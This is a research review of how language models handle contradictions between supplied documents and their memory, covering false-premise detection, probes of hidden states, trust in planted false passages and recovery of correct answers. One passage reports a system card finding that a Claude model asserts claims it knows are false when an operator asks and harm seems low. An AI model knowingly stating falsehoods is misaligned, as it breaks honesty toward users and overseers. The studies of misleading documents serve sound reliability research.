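A model can notice that a document conflicts with its memory only if it remembers the relevant fact. When two documents in the context disagree, the model can compare the two statements directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 5,781 items of this second kind for *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. Three of their six types of conflict have a right answer. In the misinformation items, one piece of evidence is false but plausible. The temporal items contain statements that were true at different times, and the inferential items contain premises or lines of reasoning that lead to different conclusions. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

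| Model | Misinformation | Temporal | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.4 | 64.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.8 | 63.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.0 | 49.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 19.5 | 24.8 |

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5 got nearly four in ten misinformation items wrong even though it was given the conflicting evidence.

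To test whether models register these conflicts at all, the researchers made a conflicting and a consistent version of each item. They then trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to tell the two versions apart from the hidden states. They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen conflicting item a higher conflict score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off score first.

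For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal conflicts were detectable in early layers, while misinformation and inferential conflicts emerged in later ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the reasoning and world knowledge they require. Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations therefore indicate fairly clearly that the evidence disagrees, yet the model answers about a quarter of the misinformation items correctly. This can happen because detecting a conflict between two statements isn't enough to identify which one is wrong.

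Models also favour whichever document comes first, which makes the problem worse. When documents described different things with the same name, the first accounted for an estimated 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's summary. Shuffling the documents did not remove this bias. The researchers then adjusted the model's hidden states as it wrote, pushing them towards the average of its states when it read each piece of evidence alone. Llama's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts. GPT-OSS-20B gained only about four points and one point, respectively.

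*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer better when told that their documents conflict. The questions were about people who share a name, such as a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist all called George Washington, and models had to give every answer that the documents supported. Qwen1.5-72B did so for 28% of the questions, and for 67% when the prompt said that the documents conflicted. Llama 3 70B, which tended to list all the answers anyway, improved only from 84% to 86%. None of the documents was false, and the prompt that mentioned the conflict also contained worked examples, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the results are what one would expect if models lose accuracy by overlooking conflicts.

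### Confidence, hidden states and real questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether models are less confident when something is wrong with a question. Wagner ran five small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions with a false premise and 500 sound ones from *CREPE*, the collection of real forum questions. For each model, he measured how well various signals separate the two groups.

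| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer the question | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference of means | 0.74–0.78 |

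Here, a small trained classifier estimates confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its own answer. This estimate is hardly better than guessing at detecting false premises, and the models answer questions with false premises as fluently as those with sound ones. Asking the model directly whether the premise is sound helps a little, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave "this premise is fine" an average score of 0.84 on false premises, compared with 0.93 on sound ones.

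The hidden states separate the two groups better. The simplest method, difference of means, averages the hidden states in each group and scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. Its AUROC of 0.78 means that it ranks the false question as more suspicious than the sound one in 78 of 100 random pairs. The signal is real but modest.

AUROCs from hidden states are much higher on another benchmark, SelfAware, at 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that uses only the words of the SelfAware questions reaches 0.87, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects than the answerable ones. *CREPE* removes most of that shortcut by taking both groups of questions from the same forum. Conflict probes such as those of Yang and colleagues may also be picking up on wording, since conflicting and consistent texts differ in wording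 as well as in consistency.

On SelfAware, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 for four of the five models, but it barely separated wrong answers from answers to questions that have no answer. A filter that holds back low-confidence answers would therefore catch many errors caused by gaps in memory but miss most answers to questions with false premises. Invented names are an exception. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about countries that don't exist, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.90, because the model is less confident about names it recognises as fictional. Tests built on nonexistent things may therefore be easier than ordinary questions with a mistaken assumption.

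### Telling a model to look for errors

Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, none of which he had used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly disputed any premise. He then tried the obvious remedy of adding an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

The instruction made both models object more often, but not much better at telling false premises from sound ones. Llama disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. For instance, it objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although Neosporin is an antibiotic ointment. Qwen disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not indicate whether a premise was false.

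Next he used the probe to choose which questions got the instruction. He set its threshold so that 35% of questions got it, and compared this with giving it to a random 35%.

| When the model gets the instruction | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound premises disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
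| For a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe fires | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe cut Llama's false challenges by three quarters, but it also removed more than 40% of the justified ones. With 120 questions per group, a figure such as 42% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the gain over the random choice is well supported, but its exact size is uncertain.

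The probe makes the challenges usefully more precise, but Wagner's own table shows much less than the rough tripling he reports. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of Llama's challenges that target a false premise rises from 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%. For Qwen it rises from 49% to 72%.

A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. Wagner therefore had a program compare the models' responses under the always-on instruction with the corrections recorded in *CREPE*. The program confirmed a correct challenge for 47% of the false-premise questions with Llama and 61% with Qwen. It confirmed the correction for 53% of the premises that Llama explicitly disputed. In the terms used for RGB, this is Llama's correction rate, and its detection rate was 74%. Some of the remaining challenges replaced one falsehood with another. Others were probably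 correct but worded differently from the recorded correction, so the program missed them and the true rate may be higher.

The measured rate of explicit challenges also depends on the definition. Wagner counted a challenge as explicit only if it contained one of a list of set phrases. For another 8% of Llama's false-premise questions, the program confirmed a correction even though the response used none of these phrases.

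### What false challenges cost

Since a model that disputed everything would have a detection rate of 100%, a detection rate needs a false-challenge rate beside it. How much the two are worth together depends on how common errors are. If π is the share of items that contain an error, d the detection rate and f the false-challenge rate, then the share of challenges that are justified is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

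Half of the questions in Wagner's experiment had a false premise, compared with a quarter in the part of *CREPE* he drew them from. With a quarter, 30% of Llama's challenges would be justified if it always got the instruction, and 50% with the probe. Suppose the same detection and false-alarm rates held for documents, and one document in twenty contained an error. Out of 1,000 documents, the version with the probe would catch 21 of the 50 faulty ones and dispute 133 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one objection in seven would be right.

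Readers who know the subject would soon learn to skip such warnings, including the ones that matter, and other readers would believe that Neosporin contains no antibiotic. An automatic system that drops disputed documents would discard 133 sound sources to remove 21 bad ones.

Withholding answers altogether is no better for sound questions. Wagner also set thresholds on the probe so that a model would answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the limit held for four of the five models, but those four would have answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. With an AUROC of around 0.7, the probe can't stop most false-premise questions while letting most sound ones through.

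### Larger and newer models

Wagner's models are small enough to run on a laptop. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations. For example, one user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. Nothing in the prompt warns the model about the problem. The model passes if it points the problem out, and fails if it recommends a book and makes up the missing detail.

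On average, the models noticed 51.5% of the faults. Two older Llama models lowered the average, with 19% and 23%. The other nine scored between 54% and 60%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.0%, GPT-5.5 at 59.6% and the much smaller, open-weight Qwen3.5-122B at 59.8%. This narrow range suggests that the models tend to miss the same kinds of fault. They did worst on requests that lacked necessary information. Those requests contain no false statement, so the rate for plain falsehoods could be different. When a model did notice a fault, it usually identified the cause correctly, and GPT-5.5 earned 92% of the available marks for doing so.

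Two of the other tests found very few false challenges. Ma and colleagues counted about 1% on their correctly worded questions, and the on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* wrongly refused one of 150. Wagner's much higher rate, 57%, came from models that were told to look for false premises. Without that instruction, Wagner's models made no false challenges, and Ma and colleagues did not give it to theirs. Models that aren't told to look for false premises seldom object to a sound question. These results don't show how many false challenges a frontier model would make if told to check every premise, which matters to anyone who plans to add such an instruction.

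Anthropic ran its own false-premise test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and reported the results in the model's system card, which describes how it was tested. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. They also aren't directly comparable with the 60% in *RPCBench*, which uses different questions and counts missing information as a fault.

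Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no section on false premises, but it reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when an operator instructs it to and the model judges the harm to be low. A better detector would not help in such a case, because the model has already recognised the claim as false.

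## Whether the model believes the document or its memory

When a document contradicts something a model remembers correctly, the model usually gives the document's answer. How often this happens ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the fact, the text and, most of all, the wording of the request. A model is sometimes right to follow a document over its memory, which can be out of date or wrong.

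### Testing only what the model knows

In the standard experiment, a tester asks a model questions without any documents and keeps only those it answers correctly. The tester then asks them again with a false document in the context and counts how often the model no longer gives the right answer. Without the filter, a model that never knew the answer can appear to trust the document over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one. The same models couldn't name the real author without the false claim either, so the claim had no correct memory to override.

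Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, ran this experiment on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly closed-book, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49 (though its rates in the table fit a total of 48). Each question then came with three short passages. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the right answer subtly and in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table gives the share of its correct closed-book answers that each model lost.

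| Passages | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Two clean, one false | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| One clean, two false | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| Three false | 0.568 | 0.563 |

For example, one model answered from memory that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, but changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages it was given were false.

Both models lost more than a third of their right answers even with clean passages. GPT-4o lost 28 of 74, compared with 42 when all three passages were false. If adding any passages at all accounts for the 28, the false content accounts for only 14 more, or 19 percentage points. In that case, taking 57% (42 of 74) as the rate at which falsehoods override GPT-4o's memory would overstate their effect threefold.

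Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages were at fault. A search program picked them using the question and the right answer, and they may have been incomplete or slightly off the point. The confidence scores support this. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each answer as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.165 points higher on average with one false passage than with clean ones, and 1.607 points higher with three. For LLaMA, the increases were 0.873 and 1.591. Because the scale stops at 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.393, so at least 60% of them were hedged. Many were probably statements that the passages didn't settle the question. With three false passages, the wrong answers were mostly assertive, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

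A model can also pass the filter with a lucky guess. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter, keeping 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that each of five recent models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were then given an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a wrong option, and in most cases they chose it. Across this test and two older benchmarks, they flagged the conflict in only about a third of their answers. Every model kept the right answer more often when it flagged the conflict, but a firm memory of the answer could explain both the flagging and the accuracy.

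### How firmly the model learned the fact

A model is more likely to follow a document that contradicts its memory when it has learned the fact only weakly. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) estimated a model's confidence from the probability it gave to the words of its closed-book answer. For every ten-point increase in that probability, the chance that the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the highest rate, an increase from 50% to 100% lowers that chance by only about 23 points.

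Larger models tend to rely more on memory. Longpre and colleagues measured this in 2021 with the memorization ratio,

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of items on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substituted one. On questions whose answers also appeared in the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Their filter kept questions that a model answered correctly with the original document, so some of the answers may have come from reading rather than memory.

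Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency across 31 models, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They also found that later training can matter more than size. Instruction training raised the share of answers that gave the remembered capital by 41 percentage points in the Ministral-3 family, but the equivalent training lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3. Seventeen of the 31 models were more likely to answer from memory when the country was one that people write about often. This made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model, perhaps because a model trained on so much text has learned even obscure capitals well.

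The language of the question can matter too. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in two languages. The models chose the correct side most often when their memory of the fact was correct in both languages, and least often when it was wrong in both.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that the effect of a subject's fame depends on how the conflict arises. The test used 450 questions, sorted by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In one condition, the model read a single false sentence before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

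| Model | False claim alone, obscure facts | False claim alone, famous facts | After the model's own answer, obscure facts | After the model's own answer, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 |

When models saw only the false claim, fame made a large difference only for Llama. Once a model had given its own answer, fame mattered for every model except Gemini. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the strength of a memory matters only when the model has recalled it. Another explanation is possible, because the published prompt also points out the conflict with the words "New source disagrees". When the user merely reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, in the same message as the false claim, the model still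 followed the claim 98% of the time.

These figures include questions that the models couldn't answer closed-book. In the reminder condition, however, GPT-5.5 followed the false claim equally often whether or not it could answer the question closed-book, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its behaviour.

### How believable the text is

Early studies seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues found that the models they tested often kept their remembered answers, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that theirs readily accepted what they read. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to how testers make the false text. Replacing one name with another leaves clues to the original. For example, ChatGPT was given a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. It still answered "Washington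 D.C.", although it was instructed to use the sentence.

Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write passages supporting false answers. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website, a royal palace and several museums. According to Jeripity Venkata, models accepted such passages about 96% of the time. A test that only swaps names can therefore make models look more resistant to misinformation than they are.

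Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that a coherent false passage is more persuasive than a bare sentence. It raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherence may not be the only reason. When they put a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29% without it. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points.

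Wu and colleagues found that the further a document strayed from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. They changed numbers by factors of up to ten and made slight, significant and comical changes to names, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Resisting absurd claims is sensible because they are less likely to be true, but it leaves users exposed to small errors, such as a slightly wrong drug dose. Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in flagging, with models objecting to nearly all of the least plausible documents but to only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

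A document's tone can affect whether a model follows it, even when the claim stays the same. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B false statements about the colours of familiar things. The model followed the claim 90% of the time when it was worded confidently (for example, that the grass was "definitely purple") and 14% of the time when it was presented as an unverified rumour. Naming a credible source, citing evidence or mentioning a consensus also made the model more likely to follow the claim. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" had almost no effect. False documents can easily include words like "definitely", so a model that trusts such wording is easy to fool.

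### Several documents, and facts that change

Repetition makes a false claim more persuasive even when it adds no evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the same false sentence twice in a row, every Pythia model preferred the false answer 85% to 97% of the time. Four or eight copies had little further effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a similar pattern with separate passages. A model trained to read many passages at once answered from memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

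Xie and colleagues found that when documents disagree with each other, models tend to choose the side that matches what they already remember. Wu and colleagues added four related background documents to each altered one, and GPT-4o followed the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. The added documents made GPT-4o only slightly less likely to follow a correct document when its memory was wrong (87% of the time instead of 90%). In Yigit-Sert's experiment, GPT-4o lost only three more answers when one of three passages was false than when the passages were clean.

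Augenstein reports that manipulated text changed language models' answers about fixed facts more easily than their answers about facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. How changeable a fact was predicted the models' resistance better than how famous it was. A sensible reader would accept a correction about the reigning football champions more readily than one about who won a prize in 2021. A model with the reported pattern would reject updates it needs and accept falsehoods about settled matters.

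It isn't clear how general this is. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that it had no effect after accounting for fame. But that test used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and it counted edits to the whole entry rather than to the specific fact. Augenstein warns that tests with artificial documents exaggerate how often models resist their context, and that conflicts with memory are rare in the text that search systems retrieve.

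### What the prompt asks for

In Jeripity Venkata's study, the instruction mattered more than any other factor. The study paired the same 100 questions with the same false sentence under two prompts. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini had followed nearly every false claim in the other conditions, so this result shows that it could use its memory but did not do so by default.

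Every document in that test was false, so the test may overstate how well "use your own knowledge" works as an easy defence. A model that obeys the instruction would presumably also ignore a correct report that Spain had won the World Cup.

Small changes in phrasing can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false capital. When they then asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, the model never preferred the true one. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it preferred the true capital 95% of the time. They fed the models raw text without the usual chat format, so the effect may be smaller in chatbots. Still, a figure for how far a model trusts documents is hard to interpret without the prompt used to measure it.

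### Attention heads that change sides

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from the document or from memory. Much of this work concerns attention heads, components in each layer that carry information from earlier words to the place where the model is about to write the next one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored heads by their importance for predicting the remembered answer or the document's answer, and called the top 5% for each "memory heads" and "context heads". It placed the conflict in the middle to late layers, where the two kinds of head bring inconsistent information together. If heads had such fixed roles, an engineer could switch off the context heads whenever a document was unreliable.

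Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the heads' roles aren't fixed. They gave a small Gemma model false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage, and measured how the answer changed when they switched off one head at a time. The table shows the change in the probability of the false answer, in percentage points, for the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence case.

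| Head switched off (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

With the single sentence, switching off any of these four heads made the false answer more likely, so all four had been lowering its probability. With the coherent passage, two of them had been raising it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the input a head receives from earlier layers, which differs between the two texts and changes the head's effect. For the same reason, the gains from individual changes don't add up. The probability of the right answer under a coherent false passage started at 3% and rose to 12% with the best single change and 24% with the best three, but fell to 14% with the best ten.

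Shih and colleagues looked instead for a signal of a claim's authority in the hidden states. They averaged the states for prompts that presented a claim as certain and for prompts that presented it as rumour, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They used claims that agreed with the model's memory so that the direction would not mix authority with conflict. Then, for false claims, they swapped the values along this direction between a "definitely" prompt and the matching "rumour" prompt. The swap closed 68% of the gap between the two prompts in how often Qwen followed the claim, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Because the swap changed both prompts, the 68% for Qwen means that each moved about a third of the way towards the other's behaviour.

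That is good evidence that the models use this signal when they choose an answer. But the direction depends on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, while one learned from those questions closed 57%. A method for controlling trust in one kind of document would need to be tested on every other kind.

### When the document deserves trust

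So far, this report has counted following the false document as a failure. Whether that failure is unreasonable depends on how reliable the document and the model's memory usually are, as a simple calculation with made-up numbers shows. Let m be the probability that memory is right and d the probability that the document is right. Assume that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give different wrong answers. They then disagree unless both are right.

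| | Memory 90% right, documents 80% right | Recent news: memory 30% right, documents 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory right, m(1 − d) | 0.180 | 0.015 |
| Only the document right, d(1 − m) | 0.080 | 0.665 |
| Neither right, (1 − m)(1 − d) | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| All disagreements | 0.280 | 0.715 |
| Chance that memory is right, given a disagreement | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that the document is right | 29% | 93% |
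| Chance that neither is right | 7% | 5% |

Each percentage is one of the upper rows divided by the total, for example 0.18/0.28 = 64%. Memory is more likely to be right than the document when m(1 − d) > d(1 − m), which simplifies to m > d. A model should therefore follow whichever source is more reliable on the question at hand. In the first column, the more reliable source is still wrong 36% of the time, which is a good reason to tell the user about the disagreement whichever answer the model gives.

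Real models can be right about news from memory far less often than the 30% in the table. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about news from March 2024, it answered 8.8% of the questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with a correct one. Even if half of all news documents were wrong, GPT-4o's memory would be right in only about 5% of its disagreements with them, so it would do better to follow the document.

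Chen and colleagues noted about their own RGB test that retrieval-augmented generation is based on the assumption that the model lacks the knowledge. The closed-book filter keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly from memory, and the tester then makes the document wrong. The model has no way to detect this selection. A model that tends to follow documents could serve users well across all their questions and still fail every item in such a test.

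The defence has limits, because a model can trust some memories more than others. It may be unsure of last week's news but almost certain that Gurnah won in 2021, and m should be its reliability on the specific question, not its average. If m is 99% and a random web page is right 80% of the time, memory is right in about 95% of disagreements, and deferring to the page is a mistake. But if official press releases are right 99.9% of the time, even a very confident model should lean towards an altered release, unless something else in it looks wrong.

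The number of documents also affects the calculation. Suppose five pages, each right 80% of the time, all contradict a memory that is 99% reliable. If the pages are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, while the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Memory then has only about a 9% chance of being right, even if wrong pages always name the same person. If the five pages are copies of one another, they count as one page, and memory's chance goes back up to 95%. It is therefore reasonable for a model to believe five altered passages that give the same false name, unless it can tell that they share a source. Seeing the same sentence twice gives it no such reason.

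The assumption that the model's errors are independent of the document's is least likely to hold for popular misconceptions, because the model may have learned the same falsehood that the document repeats. If so, the two agree, and a check for disagreement misses the error.

### Trust and the error correction rate

A low error correction rate is weak evidence that a model trusts documents too much, because the rate counts only the documents the model flags. A model could flag and correct 7 of 100 false documents, repeat the false answer from the other 93, and still have a correction rate of 100%. Luo and colleagues found that repeating a false answer without flagging the document was the most common failure among their five models.

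When a model flags an error but still answers wrongly, it has trusted the document too much only if it repeats the planted name. Luo and colleagues saw this most often in the Gemini and Qwen models. If the model gives a different wrong name, such as "Annie Ernaux", trusting the document less wouldn't have helped. RGB's scoring doesn't distinguish between these two errors, so Qwen-2.5-32B's 13 wrong answers after flagging an error could be of either kind.

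Low accuracy with false documents is better evidence that a model trusts them, provided that the model knew the answers and the tester counts how often it gives the document's false answer. To find out whether that trust is misplaced, the tester also needs cases in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on false ones. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of case. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each followed it 90% of the time. When only memory was right, GPT-4o kept its own answer 33% of the time and Claude Opus 59%. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling which source to believe, and it didn't resist false documents simply by distrusting all documents.

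## Where the right answer comes from once an error is flagged

A model that rejects Louise Glück as the winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature still has to come up with Abdulrazak Gurnah. It can get the right name from its memory, another document in the context, a new search, or reasoning about the rest of the text. Any of these can fail, and some questions have no true answer.

### Four sources for a replacement

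The quickest source of the right answer is the model's own memory. This should work in tests that use the closed-book filter, but elsewhere the model's memory may be enough to cast doubt on a claim without supplying the correct one.

Memory is weakest on recent events. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC news. All the events were newer than the models' training data. With web search switched off, chatbots correctly answered 51% to 61% of the questions about the United States and Canada, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Switching search on raised accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

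Another document helps only if it contains the answer. When Amamou and colleagues limited GPT-4o-mini to a graph built from altered documents, it corrected none of the errors it flagged.

A new search can find the right answer or bring in another wrong one. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases the search found nothing useful, and in 33% it found a source on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure it found on another website. In another 8% of cases, the chatbot relied on its own beliefs or reasoning instead of what it had found. All three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, so these shares are approximate. The questions were sound, but a model that searches after flagging an error depends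 on the same search engine.

**Reasoning about the rest of the text** works when the surrounding text contains clues to the right answer. In one clinical note, a 23-year-old man collapsed while pitching in a baseball game. He has a double apical impulse (a heartbeat that can be felt twice on the chest wall) and no murmur, but the note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Aortic stenosis normally causes a murmur, and the findings fit hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, much better. A model can work this out from the note only if it also knows the relevant medicine.

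### When no answer is better than a new one

A model that flags an error but can't find the right name can also abstain. By answering "The release is wrong about Glück, but I don't know who won," it at least avoids adding a second falsehood.

Abstaining is the only good option when there is no replacement to find. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. In the passage, many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election, and the question is whose key figures mostly kept theirs. The answer isn't in the passage, so the expected response is "unanswerable". In Ministral 3B, a small model, the components that the paper links to abstaining signalled strongly for it, but the model's output still leaned slightly towards answering.

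A model that abstains too readily withholds right answers. Wagner tested rules for when a model should answer, with one limit on wrong answers and another on answers to unanswerable questions. Under these limits, Llama-3.1-8B could give only 31% of its correct answers with a single confidence threshold, but 75% with separate thresholds for whether the question was answerable and whether the model's answer was right. The questions came from SelfAware, where the wording alone often reveals which ones are unanswerable, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

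Some testers define abstention broadly enough to include correction. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A refusal counts as abstaining, and so does "Leopards don't have wings", even if the model then answers a corrected version of the question. A score based on this definition doesn't show how often the user learned what was wrong.

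### A false-premise test of news chatbots

Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on news questions that contain a false premise. They took questions about the United States and Canada from four days and changed one fact in each, such as who had done something or when. They gave the resulting 100 questions, each with six answer options, to four chatbots with web search switched on. They left out GPT-4o-mini, which was already much weaker on ordinary questions, and Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the altered questions.

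A chatbot counted as detecting the false premise if its reasoning explicitly flagged or corrected it. Accuracy depended only on the chatbot's final choice of option. The first three columns below are percentages from the researchers' summary page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*. The other columns are calculated from those three.

| Chatbot | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, altered questions | Detection | Flagged but wrong, at least | Right but not flagged, at least | Share of flagged questions marked right |
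|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 | 70 | 59 | 0 | 11 | 49–100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 0 | 44–69% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92 | 46 | 78 | 32 | 0 | 31–59% |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 19 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 0–53% |

Claude flagged 78 questions but got only 46 right, so it answered at least 78 − 46 = 32 of the flagged questions wrongly. Grok got 70 right but flagged only 59, so at least 70 − 59 = 11 of its right answers were to questions it hadn't flagged.

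The last column gives the range of possible values for the share of flagged questions each model answered correctly, since the totals don't determine it exactly. Claude answered 54 questions wrongly, so it must have answered at least 78 − 54 = 24 of its 78 flagged questions correctly, and at most 46. Grok's range overlaps with both Claude's and Gemini's, so Grok may have been no better than they were at answering correctly after flagging an error, even though it had the highest accuracy.

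Suzgun and colleagues conclude that detecting a false premise and recovering the right answer are partly independent abilities, though they caution that four models is a small sample. In their reading, Grok's search often recovered the correct information even when Grok hadn't detected the false premise, while Claude detected the deception but then either failed to find the correct alternative or chose a wrong option.

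### Which answers counted as right

That reading depends on what counted as a right answer. The paper describes two ways to succeed, rejecting the false premise or recovering the true facts despite it. But its abstract calls accuracy on the altered questions the "abstention rate", and a figure caption describes a correct final answer as one in which the model abstains. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, also calls the measure "abstention" accuracy.

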